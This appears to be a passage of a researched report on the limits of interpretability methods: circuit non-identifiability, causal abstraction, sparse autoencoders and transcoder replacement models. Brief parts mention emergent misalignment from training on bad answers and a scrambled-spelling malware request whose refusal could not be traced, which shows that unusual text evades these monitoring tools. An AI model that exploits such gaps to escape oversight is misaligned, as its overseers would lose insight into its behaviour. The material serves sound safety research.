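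### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Better tests would help most if there were a single right explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether there is one in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

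A network could build XOR from simpler logical operations in several ways. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Or it could check whether the first is 1 without the second, or the second without the first. The two methods always give the same answer but take different steps to reach it. When both inputs are 1, one of the first method's two checks succeeds, while both of the second method's checks fail.

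The researchers first ran every possible circuit, or part of the network, on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in these circuits as a logical operation and found an average of about 536 consistent sets of labels per circuit, or 45,543 explanations in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate results. To test a match, they changed these results in both the algorithm and the network and compared the outputs. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so testing by intervention didn't narrow the explanations down to one either.

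Some of this ambiguity probably comes from the labels. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one is 1, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "at least one input is 1" if the cut-off is 0.3, and "both inputs are 1" if it is 0.7. Both labels fit, but the neuron is simply adding up its inputs. An explanation that allowed graded values would replace both labels with one. The total also counts every placement of the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, and a user may not care about some of these differences.

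As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when they started from circuits, and fewer than 2% did when they started from algorithms. Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the options to one.

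Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. Language models are far larger than these networks, which would suggest more explanations, but they also learn far more tasks, which would suggest fewer. Méloux and colleagues also checked a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that each reproduced those layers' part of the computation. But the researchers acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models, for which nobody can do a full count.

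In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can determine it uniquely. By analogy, Méloux and colleagues say that mechanistic explanations are not identifiable under the field's current tests. One response is to accept this, as physicists do with two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. They use whichever is more convenient. This approach may suit someone who needs an explanation only to predict or control a model, but it doesn't suit someone who wants to know which steps the model takes.

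Another response is to set a stricter standard for explanations. The search for circuits required only that a part of the network compute XOR by itself, which doesn't show that the full network relies on that part. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring researchers to show that every component they leave out has no causal role. This would rule out some of the 85 circuits, but it is unclear whether only one would remain.

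### Matching any network to any algorithm

Causal abstraction is the formal basis for the second approach, which starts from an algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing the algorithm's intermediate results has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

A simple algorithm for the task with names has one intermediate result, which records whether the giver is mentioned first or second. In "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the giver is mentioned second, so the answer is the first name, Mary. In "Anna and Tom … Anna gave a drink to", the giver is mentioned first, so the answer is the second name, Tom. To test whether a model uses this algorithm, researchers run it on the first sentence but replace the part of the activation thought to record the giver's position with its value from the second sentence. If it does, it should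 now answer "John", the second name in the first sentence. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the model gives the predicted answer.

Before running this test, researchers have to find the part of the activation that records the order. They train an alignment map, which rewrites the activation as a new list of numbers, in the hope that a few of these will contain the order. They swap those numbers and convert the list back into an activation. In most studies the map is linear, such as a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require it to be.

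In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as finite texts are. At every layer, different inputs must produce different activations, and each possible output must have some activation that leads to it. The network must solve the task and have room for the algorithm's intermediate results in the right order. The researchers consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though the two about activations can fail.

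An unrestricted map can act as a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, the map can link each activation to its input, and so to what the algorithm would do with that input. After a swap, the map only has to give an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires, and the assumptions guarantee that one exists. The agreement then comes from the map, so it doesn't show how the network solves the task.

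Sutter and colleagues tested whether an algorithm for the order of names matched Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest models learn the task in training. With a sufficiently complex map between the algorithm and the model, the match was perfectly accurate at every size even before training, when the weights were still random. An untrained model has learned no algorithm for the task, so the match can't show how it works.

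Powerful maps can also hide real differences. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the algorithm much less well in the third layer than in the first two, which might suggest that the network stores the intermediate results in the earlier layers. The difference disappeared with a non-linear map.

The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. One algorithm for the small network, which copied the first input, stayed at about 50% accuracy whichever map the researchers used. They think their non-linear map wasn't powerful enough. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A map that works like a lookup table should fail this way, so testing on new names is a useful safeguard.

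Another safeguard is to allow only linear maps. In the model with 410 million parameters, the accuracy of these maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as expected if the maps detect something the model has learned. But sometimes a linear map was more accurate than the model, which suggests that linear maps too can learn part of the task. The restriction also assumes that the model stores the relevant information linearly, and the circle of weekdays suggests that this may not always be true.

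Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which kinds of map to allow. Linear maps are sensible if there is independent reason to think the information is stored linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, with no agreed way to do so. The theorem doesn't refute studies that used linear maps, because it concerns maps without that restriction. But it means that a perfect match is evidence about a network only if researchers also assume something about how the network stores information.

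### How hard is it to search every circuit?

Méloux and colleagues could check every circuit only because their networks were tiny. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small can form 2¹⁴⁴ different sets, or about 2 × 10⁴³, even without counting individual connections. Fully testing whether a known circuit of 26 heads is complete would mean checking about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample.

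A cleverer method might avoid checking every set. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) used complexity theory to study how hard such problems are. Méloux and colleagues cite their work to claim that enumerating all the circuits of a complex model is computationally intractable, and suggest that mechanistic interpretability may therefore have fundamental limits.

Results of this kind usually concern the worst case. They show that no practical method is likely to work for every possible network, but the hardest networks may look nothing like trained ones. The difficulty depends on how components interact. If the importance of each head in GPT-2 small didn't depend on the others, researchers could find the important ones by deleting each of the 144 heads in turn. If some heads had one backup, researchers would also have to test all 10,296 pairs, and if some had two, all 487,344 sets of three. In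 the worst case, researchers can see a component's role only by deleting a large and particular combination of others.

GPT-2 small seems to lie between these extremes. Testing heads one at a time was enough to find the name movers, but the backups became apparent only after the researchers deleted all three name movers together. The search that exposed the circuit's incompleteness added heads one by one, always choosing the one that increased the gap most, so it didn't have to test the millions of other subsets. Such shortcuts often find good circuits and can find flaws in them, but failing to find a flaw doesn't prove that there is none.

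## What do sparse autoencoders leave out, and what do they add?

The circuit for names in GPT-2 small consists of whole attention heads. To find smaller units, many researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few directions from a dictionary.

The rewritten activation is a substitute for the original. It can omit information that the model uses, and it can contain entries that look meaningful but don't correspond to anything the model learned.

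### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder takes an activation $h$ and computes a strength for every entry in the dictionary. There are usually many times more entries than there are numbers in $h$, but nearly all the strengths are zero. The decoder multiplies each entry's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get a reconstruction, $\hat{h}$:

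$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $z$ is the list of strengths, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets negative values to zero. In the original version, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

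Researchers choose $\lambda$, the weight of the penalty. L0 is the number of entries with a non-zero strength, usually averaged over many activations. Researchers don't specify in advance which features the dictionary should contain, so they label the entries afterwards, often by asking a language model to summarise the texts that activate each one.

Suppose that an activation is (2, 1.5, 0.1), and that the dictionary has one entry along each axis. With $\lambda$ = 0.2, these strengths give the lowest loss:

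| Entry | Amount in the activation | Strength | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 2 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| "capital" | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| "past tense" | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

Two entries are active, so L0 is 2. The squared error is 3 × 0.1² = 0.03 and the penalty is 0.2 × 3.3 = 0.66, for a total of 0.69. A perfect reconstruction would have no error but a penalty of 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72. Training therefore favours a reconstruction that understates the two strong features and drops the weak one. (In a real dictionary the directions overlap, so the calculation is less tidy.)

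Newer designs avoid much of the understatement. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes several of these designs. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest strengths instead of penalising all of them. BatchTopK fixes only the average number, so a complicated activation can use more entries than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry. All of these designs still leave something out, because they can use only a few entries at a time.

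### How much goes missing

To find out how much the missing information matters, researchers replace the original activation with the reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises. They often compare this with the rise from using zeros instead. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, and that it rises to 2.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with zeros. The reconstruction's rise is about 3% of the rise with zeros (0.2/6), so researchers would say it recovers 97% of the loss. But zeros nearly destroy the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. In this example, the rise of 0.2 still increases perplexity by 22%.

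Gao, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million entries on activations from GPT-4 (*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024). When they replaced the original activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

Larger dictionaries have smaller errors, but Gao and colleagues found that the error seemed to level off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested whether the remaining error could be predicted from the original activation, which would be impossible if it were random noise. They fitted linear maps to about 150,000 activations from Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and tested them on another 97,000. The maps explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the size of the error and 15% to 72% of the variance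 in the error vector itself, depending on the dictionary. The dictionaries were therefore repeatedly missing some of the same directions. Large dictionaries also reconstructed mostly the same tokens poorly as small ones did.

The part of the error that a linear map couldn't predict may be harder to eliminate. In the middle layers, its size stayed about constant as the dictionaries grew with L0 held fixed. When Engels and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on each part of the error, the one trained on the unpredictable part reconstructed it less accurately than the other did its own part, and its entries were less interpretable. A slower, more accurate method of choosing the strengths barely reduced the unpredictable part, so a poor encoder is probably not the main cause. The model may represent some information in a form that a short list of directions can't capture.

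### What the missing part does

Both parts of the error affect the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues found that each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size.

Gurnee (2024) found that reconstruction errors raised the loss more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that dictionaries miss especially important information. According to Engels and colleagues, later work found that this gap disappears when the random changes point in the direction of the difference between two real activations. A model is probably less sensitive to changes in directions that its activations rarely take. The missing information therefore matters, but not necessarily more than the information the dictionaries capture.

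Some circuits also depend on what the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2025) built circuits from dictionary entries and included the reconstruction errors as separate, uninterpreted parts. Removing the errors from the residual stream did far more damage than removing those from the attention and MLP outputs. An important part of the computation can therefore remain unexplained even when every dictionary entry in a circuit is labeled.

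The error also complicates experiments. To test whether an entry affects the model's answer, a researcher can change its strength from $z$ to $z'$ and put the new reconstruction into the model. But this also removes the error, so any change in the answer could come from that instead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a way to keep the error by adding only the change to the original activation:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

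In the example above, switching off "Texas" this way gives (0.1, 1.5, 0.1), so only the first number changes. Using the new reconstruction instead would give (0, 1.4, 0), which changes all three. But keeping the error leaves 0.1 of "Texas" in the activation. If the model's answer stayed the same, the researcher couldn't tell whether "Texas" was irrelevant or the remaining 0.1 was enough to produce that answer.

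### Good reconstructions from the wrong features

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well without containing the features that produced them. The true features of a language model are unknown, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used artificial activations made from known features. These features were 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 present at a time. The paper gave four types of autoencoder the correct dictionary size and L0.

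When all 3,200 features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only three. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as is probably the case in language, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK found only 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%. Nearly all the features they found were among the most common.

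This test is difficult because it packs 32 times as many features as dimensions into a small space. Its features also occur independently of each other, unlike features in a language model. But it shows that a good reconstruction isn't enough evidence that a dictionary has found the right features, and that rare features are the most likely to be missing. Research on real models also suggests that dictionaries learn common features first. This is a problem for anyone looking for a dangerous behaviour that a model rarely shows.

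TopK's success also depended on how many entries it kept active per activation, and nobody knows the right number for a language model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test, with 128 features, in which a TopK dictionary recovered 98.4% of the features with 20 active entries but only 23.4% with 50.

### Entries that split or absorb a feature

Some entries correspond to real features but divide them in misleading ways. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one entry with several more specific ones. An entry for punctuation might become separate entries for commas, full stops and brackets. This may be harmless, since both versions can be accurate, but researchers can't treat an entry as a basic unit of the model, because how finely the dictionary divides features depends partly on the size they chose for it.

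Feature absorption, studied in *A Is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2025), is more misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) gives the example of a dictionary entry for words that start with L. If the dictionary also has an entry for the word "lion", the general entry may stay inactive on "lion".

The sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary that combines separate features into one entry. Suppose a model represents "lion" and "starts with L" as two directions at right angles, each with a strength of 1. An accurate dictionary would use two entries for "lion", with a total strength of 2. A single entry pointing halfway between the two directions would reconstruct the activation just as well, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41. This would lower the penalty and reduce L0, the number of active entries, from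 2 to 1.

A researcher who saw the general entry activate on "lamp", "letter" and "long" would probably label it correctly. On "lion", the general entry is inactive, and the information about the first letter is in the "lion" entry, whose label wouldn't mention it. She could therefore wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the first letter of "lion". If she switched off the general entry to stop the model from using first letters, the model could still use them for "lion".

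More training data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that dictionaries trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens often had less absorption than those trained on 500 million. This makes sense if absorption helps minimise the loss, since it would still do so with more data.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

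Training an autoencoder starts from random weights. If there were one correct set of features and training found it, the starting point wouldn't matter. Paulo and Belrose tested this by training two autoencoders on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changed only the random seed, which determines the starting weights.

The researchers paired each of the 32,768 entries in one dictionary with an entry in the other, choosing the pairs that were most similar overall. They did this separately for the encoder and the decoder, and counted an entry as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. Only 42% of the entries were shared. For dictionaries of 131,000 entries trained on Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared. When they trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about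 35% of the entries in any one dictionary appeared in none of the other eight.

Entries that appeared in several dictionaries tended to be easier to interpret, but some that appeared in only one also had clear and accurate labels, such as an entry for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. A clear label therefore doesn't guarantee that another training run would find the same entry.

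The overlap depends on the method. Older autoencoders with a penalty on the strengths overlapped more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had found more than 90% overlap between smaller dictionaries of this kind. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. Ghosh and colleagues found that entries take much longer to settle than reconstructions do. They compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were only slightly worse, but only 2% of the entries closely matched. After 50 million, 29% did.

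Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give a more reassuring account of what changes between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with a dictionary of 16,384 entries, and counted how often each entry reappeared in the others. On average, an entry had a match in about 75% of the other dictionaries, though most entries appeared either in nearly all of them or in almost none. They compared only the decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's.

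The unstable entries mattered less. They were active on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and often responded to word fragments. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable entries as stable ones to make up for their lower frequency. Removing the stable entries still did much more damage to the reconstructions and GPT-2's predictions.

Together, the unstable entries covered nearly the same region of activation space in every run, so they weren't simply noise. Two dictionaries can describe the same plane with different pairs of directions. If a model represents weekdays on a circle, for instance, there may be no single correct way to divide that circle into entries. In such cases, researchers can reproduce the group of entries but not a claim about any one of them.

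### Readable entries from models that learned nothing

Researchers often take readable entries as a sign that an autoencoder has found what a model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training autoencoders on models with random weights.

The researchers used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and compared each trained model with several randomised versions. Another language model labelled 100 entries per dictionary, then used each label to try to identify where in a text the entry was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version did better in smaller models. As a control, the researchers replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh random numbers, and the scores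 fell almost to chance.

A random transformer still processes each token consistently, so its activations contain information about which token it received. An autoencoder can turn this into an entry that responds to a particular token, and a label naming that token will be accurate. Heap and colleagues found that entries from random models tended to respond to just one or a few different tokens in every layer. In trained models, entries in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. The usual score didn't measure this difference between the dictionaries.

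The result may also depend on the kind of data. Heap and colleagues cite earlier work on chess, in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Useful concepts in chess may not correspond to single tokens as neatly as many concepts in language do.

Korznikov and colleagues made a different comparison. They kept the trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and instead prevented parts of the autoencoder from learning. One version had random directions in its dictionary, and another had a random encoder. A third could adjust its directions but had to keep them close to their random starting points, with a similarity of at least 0.8. They measured how much of the variance each version explained and how well a single entry could identify a property of a text, such as its language, where 0.5 is chance. They also tested whether changing the entries could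 edit one fact without affecting others, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Identifying a property | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
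| random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The dictionary with random directions achieved 87% of the trained one's advantage over chance at identifying a property. With 73,728 entries, some will match almost any property by accident. Labels for the dictionary that stayed near its starting point were also nearly as accurate as those for the trained one, scoring about 0.88 compared with 0.90.

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their random baselines "match" trained dictionaries. No single baseline matched them on every test, and the headline figures use the best baseline for each test. Across several models and layers, the trained dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They were also significantly better at identifying properties in 21 of 30 comparisons and at editing facts in 20 of 30.

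The third version isn't very random either, because its directions still have considerable room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have up to 36% of its squared length in a new direction. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, this share fell to about 10%, but the score for editing facts fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, so the result doesn't depend entirely on that room to learn. The tests detect some of what training adds, but a dictionary can get most of its score without it. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on sparse autoencoders.

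### Do dictionaries help with practical tasks?

Researchers can use practical tasks to judge a sparse autoencoder's dictionary without knowing the model's true features. If the autoencoder separates the model's concepts well, its dictionary entries should make those concepts easier to detect or control.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear classifier trained directly on the model's activations was almost perfect, even on kinds of prompts absent from its training data. A classifier limited to one dictionary entry did noticeably worse. With more entries, it could fit the training data but was less reliable on unfamiliar prompts than the classifier trained on activations. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority.

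In a broader comparison, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) trained classifiers to detect 113 different properties from a model's activations. The classifiers used either dictionary entries or simple methods such as logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. The researchers tested conditions where a dictionary of meaningful concepts should help, including very little training data, incorrect labels and test data that differed from the training data. Dictionaries gave better results on some datasets, but adding them to the options didn't consistently improve the results when the researchers chose the best method for each dataset in advance.

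Some earlier results were more positive, partly because researchers compared the dictionaries with weaker baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues found that combining dictionary entries from all the tokens in a text seemed to give an advantage, but much of it disappeared when they let the simpler classifiers combine information across tokens too. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the studies also differ in other ways, so the choice of baseline may not explain every disagreement.

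One recent test of controlling a model gave similar results. Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that a direction calculated from the original activations scored 84.5, while the same method applied to dictionary entries scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap.

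These results count against using sparse autoencoders to detect or control a known property. A classifier trained for one task can use all the information in an activation, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without reference to the task and discards some of that information. But the tests cover only properties that researchers already knew to look for, so they don't measure whether a sparse autoencoder can reveal unexpected ones.

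### Finding what nobody was looking for

Wang, la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made one such discovery in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studied why a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers can start to behave badly in unrelated situations. They compared the strengths of dictionary entries before and after this training and found several associated with misbehaving characters. One, which they called a "toxic persona", had an especially strong effect on the behaviour. The researchers didn't need to guess in advance that the model represented such a character. They could also test its importance by changing the entry's strength, so their conclusion didn't depend on the label alone.

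Dictionaries can also help researchers remove a property. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe LangSAE, a method that identifies and removes the entries that encode a text's language, so that a search system can match texts by meaning across languages.

Better training may fix some of the problems. Matryoshka autoencoders train a series of nested dictionaries, and the smaller ones have to reconstruct activations by themselves. This discourages specific entries from absorbing general ones. In Korznikov and colleagues' artificial test, however, Matryoshka autoencoders still found fewer than a tenth of the features when some were more common than others. Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the entries that reappeared most often across many training runs. After a little more training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary and was more stable.

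As of October 2026, no standard test could show that a dictionary had found the features a language model uses. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend matching the evidence to the claim. A researcher should test a label on new examples, including some chosen because they are easily confused with the labelled property. To support a claim about how the model works, she also has to intervene on the model, account for the reconstruction error and check for alternative pathways.

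Chris Olah's note on mechanistic faithfulness helps explain when a dictionary's faults matter most. A dictionary that describes a model's representations only has to make them understandable. Two dictionaries trained from different seeds could do this in different ways, which need not be a problem, although omission and absorption can still make a description misleading. But a dictionary that replaces part of the model's computation, as a transcoder does, can also mislead researchers about how the model gets from one representation to the next.

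## How closely does a replacement model built from readable parts match the original?

A sparse autoencoder describes a model's activation at one point, but not how an MLP layer turns one activation into the next. Researchers need to know this to trace an answer back to the prompt. To make that step readable, they can train a sparse network to imitate each MLP layer, swap these networks into the model, and study the result, which is called a replacement model.

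### Imitating a layer instead of describing an activation

Dictionary entries alone reveal little about what happens inside an MLP layer, because each entry usually involves many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an entry for Polish surnames before an MLP layer and another entry after it. An intervention on one sentence might show that the first entry helps activate the second. But researchers would have to test more sentences to learn whether English surnames have the same effect, or whether Polish surnames always do.

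A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, and only the target is different:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Here $x$ is the layer's input, $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's output, and $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$. The second term is the same sparsity penalty as before.

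With transcoders in place of the neurons, the direct effect of one feature on a later one at the same token is a simple product:

$$\text{contribution} = z_i \times (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The earlier feature writes along the direction $d_i$, and the later one reads along $e_j$. Suppose that a later feature reads along (1, 0.5), a feature for Polish surnames writes along (2, 1), and one for English surnames writes along (1, −2). The dot products are 2.5 and 0, and they stay the same from sentence to sentence even though the features' strengths vary. Whenever the Polish-surname feature is active, it therefore raises the later feature through this direct link, while the English-surname feature never does.

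Dunefsky and colleagues used the same idea to interpret a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small without looking at any text. They multiplied its reading direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all surname endings.

Transcoders seem to be about as readable as sparse autoencoders. In a blind comparison of 50 random features from each, 41 transcoder features and 38 autoencoder features showed a clear pattern. In models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, replacing one MLP layer with a transcoder preserved the model's predictions at least as well as using an autoencoder with similar sparsity.

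A transcoder bypasses the layer's neurons, so it may compute the right output differently from the original layer, as happens in some toy models.

### Features that write to several layers

The team at Anthropic that traced the Dallas example used a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and every later one. Ameisen and colleagues define it as follows:

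$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the strengths of the features that read from it, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output. The reconstruction for layer 3, for example, sums contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3. Training jointly minimises the reconstruction error across all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

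A cross-layer transcoder makes explanations shorter than a separate transcoder for each layer does. For an analogy between capital cities, the average path from the prompt to the answer had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders.

But the shorter path may leave out steps that the original model takes. In the original, the MLP at layer 3 can use only what is in the residual stream at that layer, whereas a cross-layer feature can determine part of the MLP's output from what it read at layer 1. In the earlier example where one feature replaced a chain of seven steps, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other in that chain. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model does this too, the cross-layer version hides it.

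Researchers trained cross-layer transcoders on Claude 3.5 Haiku and on a small 18-layer research model. The largest one for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### How often the outputs match

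Ameisen and colleagues built the replacement model by substituting the transcoder's reconstruction for every MLP output and leaving the attention layers unchanged. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement and the original ranked the same token first on about 50% of prompts.

As in Salfati's experiments with linear maps, errors add up because each replaced layer changes the input to the next. Replacement models built from larger transcoders matched the original more often, and cross-layer transcoders did better than separate ones for each layer.

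The researchers also deliberately made the test hard. From random passages of the kind used to train language models, they kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, which removed easy tokens that almost any imitation would get right. Suppose the original gives the correct token a probability of 0.40 and the next most likely token 0.35. Their logits differ by ln(0.40/0.35), or about 0.13, so an error of 0.5 in favour of the second token changes the answer. If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.02, the difference is about 3.9, and the same error doesn't change the answer. The 50% agreement rate therefore probably understates how often the two models would agree on ordinary text.

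Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, a study of how language models manage notes about a user. They replaced the MLP layers of Qwen-3 0.6B with one transcoder per layer. The replacement and the original ranked the same token first on 98.7% of prompts (148 out of 150). In versions with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters, agreement was between 97.3% and 98.7%.

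These results don't show that the newer replacement model is nearly twice as good. The prompts came from three narrow tasks: extracting facts from a conversation, deciding what to do with a stored fact, and answering a question from stored facts. Each prompt ended partway through a structured answer, and in the second task the only valid continuations were "ADD", "UPDATE", "DELETE" and "NONE". The model was probably confident on many of these prompts, and the researchers didn't report excluding those prompts from the comparison.

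The two studies also used different models and different kinds of transcoder. Mao and colleagues add a correction for each layer's error when they trace circuits. When describing the comparison, they don't say whether they included this correction. If they did, near-perfect agreement would be unsurprising. A fair comparison would need the same prompts, the same rule for selecting them and no corrections.

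In the smallest model, Mao and colleagues found no features with a detectable effect on extracting facts or answering from them. They argue that the 98.7% figure rules out poor transcoders as the reason. But a close match in output doesn't rule this out, because transcoders could reproduce each layer's output well and still divide it into features that the model doesn't use, as sparse autoencoders did in the tests with artificial features.

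### Making the two models agree on one prompt

A replacement model that gives a different answer can't explain the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore adjust the replacement model separately for each prompt they study. One such prompt is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the original 18-layer model continues with "DAG" to complete the acronym.

The researchers first run the original model on the prompt and record how much weight each attention head gives each position. The replacement model uses these weights as fixed numbers. The researchers also record and fix the divisors used in normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before a layer uses it. With the weights and divisors fixed, each feature's direct effect on another is a constant multiple of its own strength.

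Next, they add corrections that make the two models match exactly on this prompt. For every layer and token, they subtract the reconstruction from the original's MLP output and add the difference to the replacement model as a constant. They call the result a local replacement model.

The corrections guarantee this match only as long as nothing changes. Suppose one number in an MLP's output is 5 and the transcoder gives 4.2, so the correction is 0.8. Now suppose an intervention on an earlier layer would lower the original's number to 3 and the transcoder's to 3.6. The correction is still 0.8, so the local replacement model gives 4.4, which is further from 3 than the transcoder's own 3.6.

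Because the method freezes attention, it can trace what information a head moved but not why the head moved it. In the acronym example, "National" seems to have almost no effect on the answer. The researchers suspect that the word affects the answer mainly by influencing where the model attends, which the method can't show.

For some prompts, the method omits the most important part of the explanation. If a passage mentions Aunt Sally and later stops at "Aunt", the method traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't show that the model attends to that word because "Aunt" came just before it, a mechanism researchers had already worked out in much smaller models. In a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, it traces the answer "B" to a feature that marks text following "(B)", but not to anything that identifies 1945 as the right year.

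The corrections also leave gaps, because they are constants and the explanation can't account for where they come from. Ameisen and colleagues describe a prompt in scrambled spelling that asked for malware, which the model refused to write. Almost everything they found at the scrambled words was reconstruction error, so they couldn't trace the refusal to its source. This matters for safety because people who try to get around a model's training often use unusual text, which a transcoder is likely to reconstruct poorly.

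### Tracing and pruning the graph

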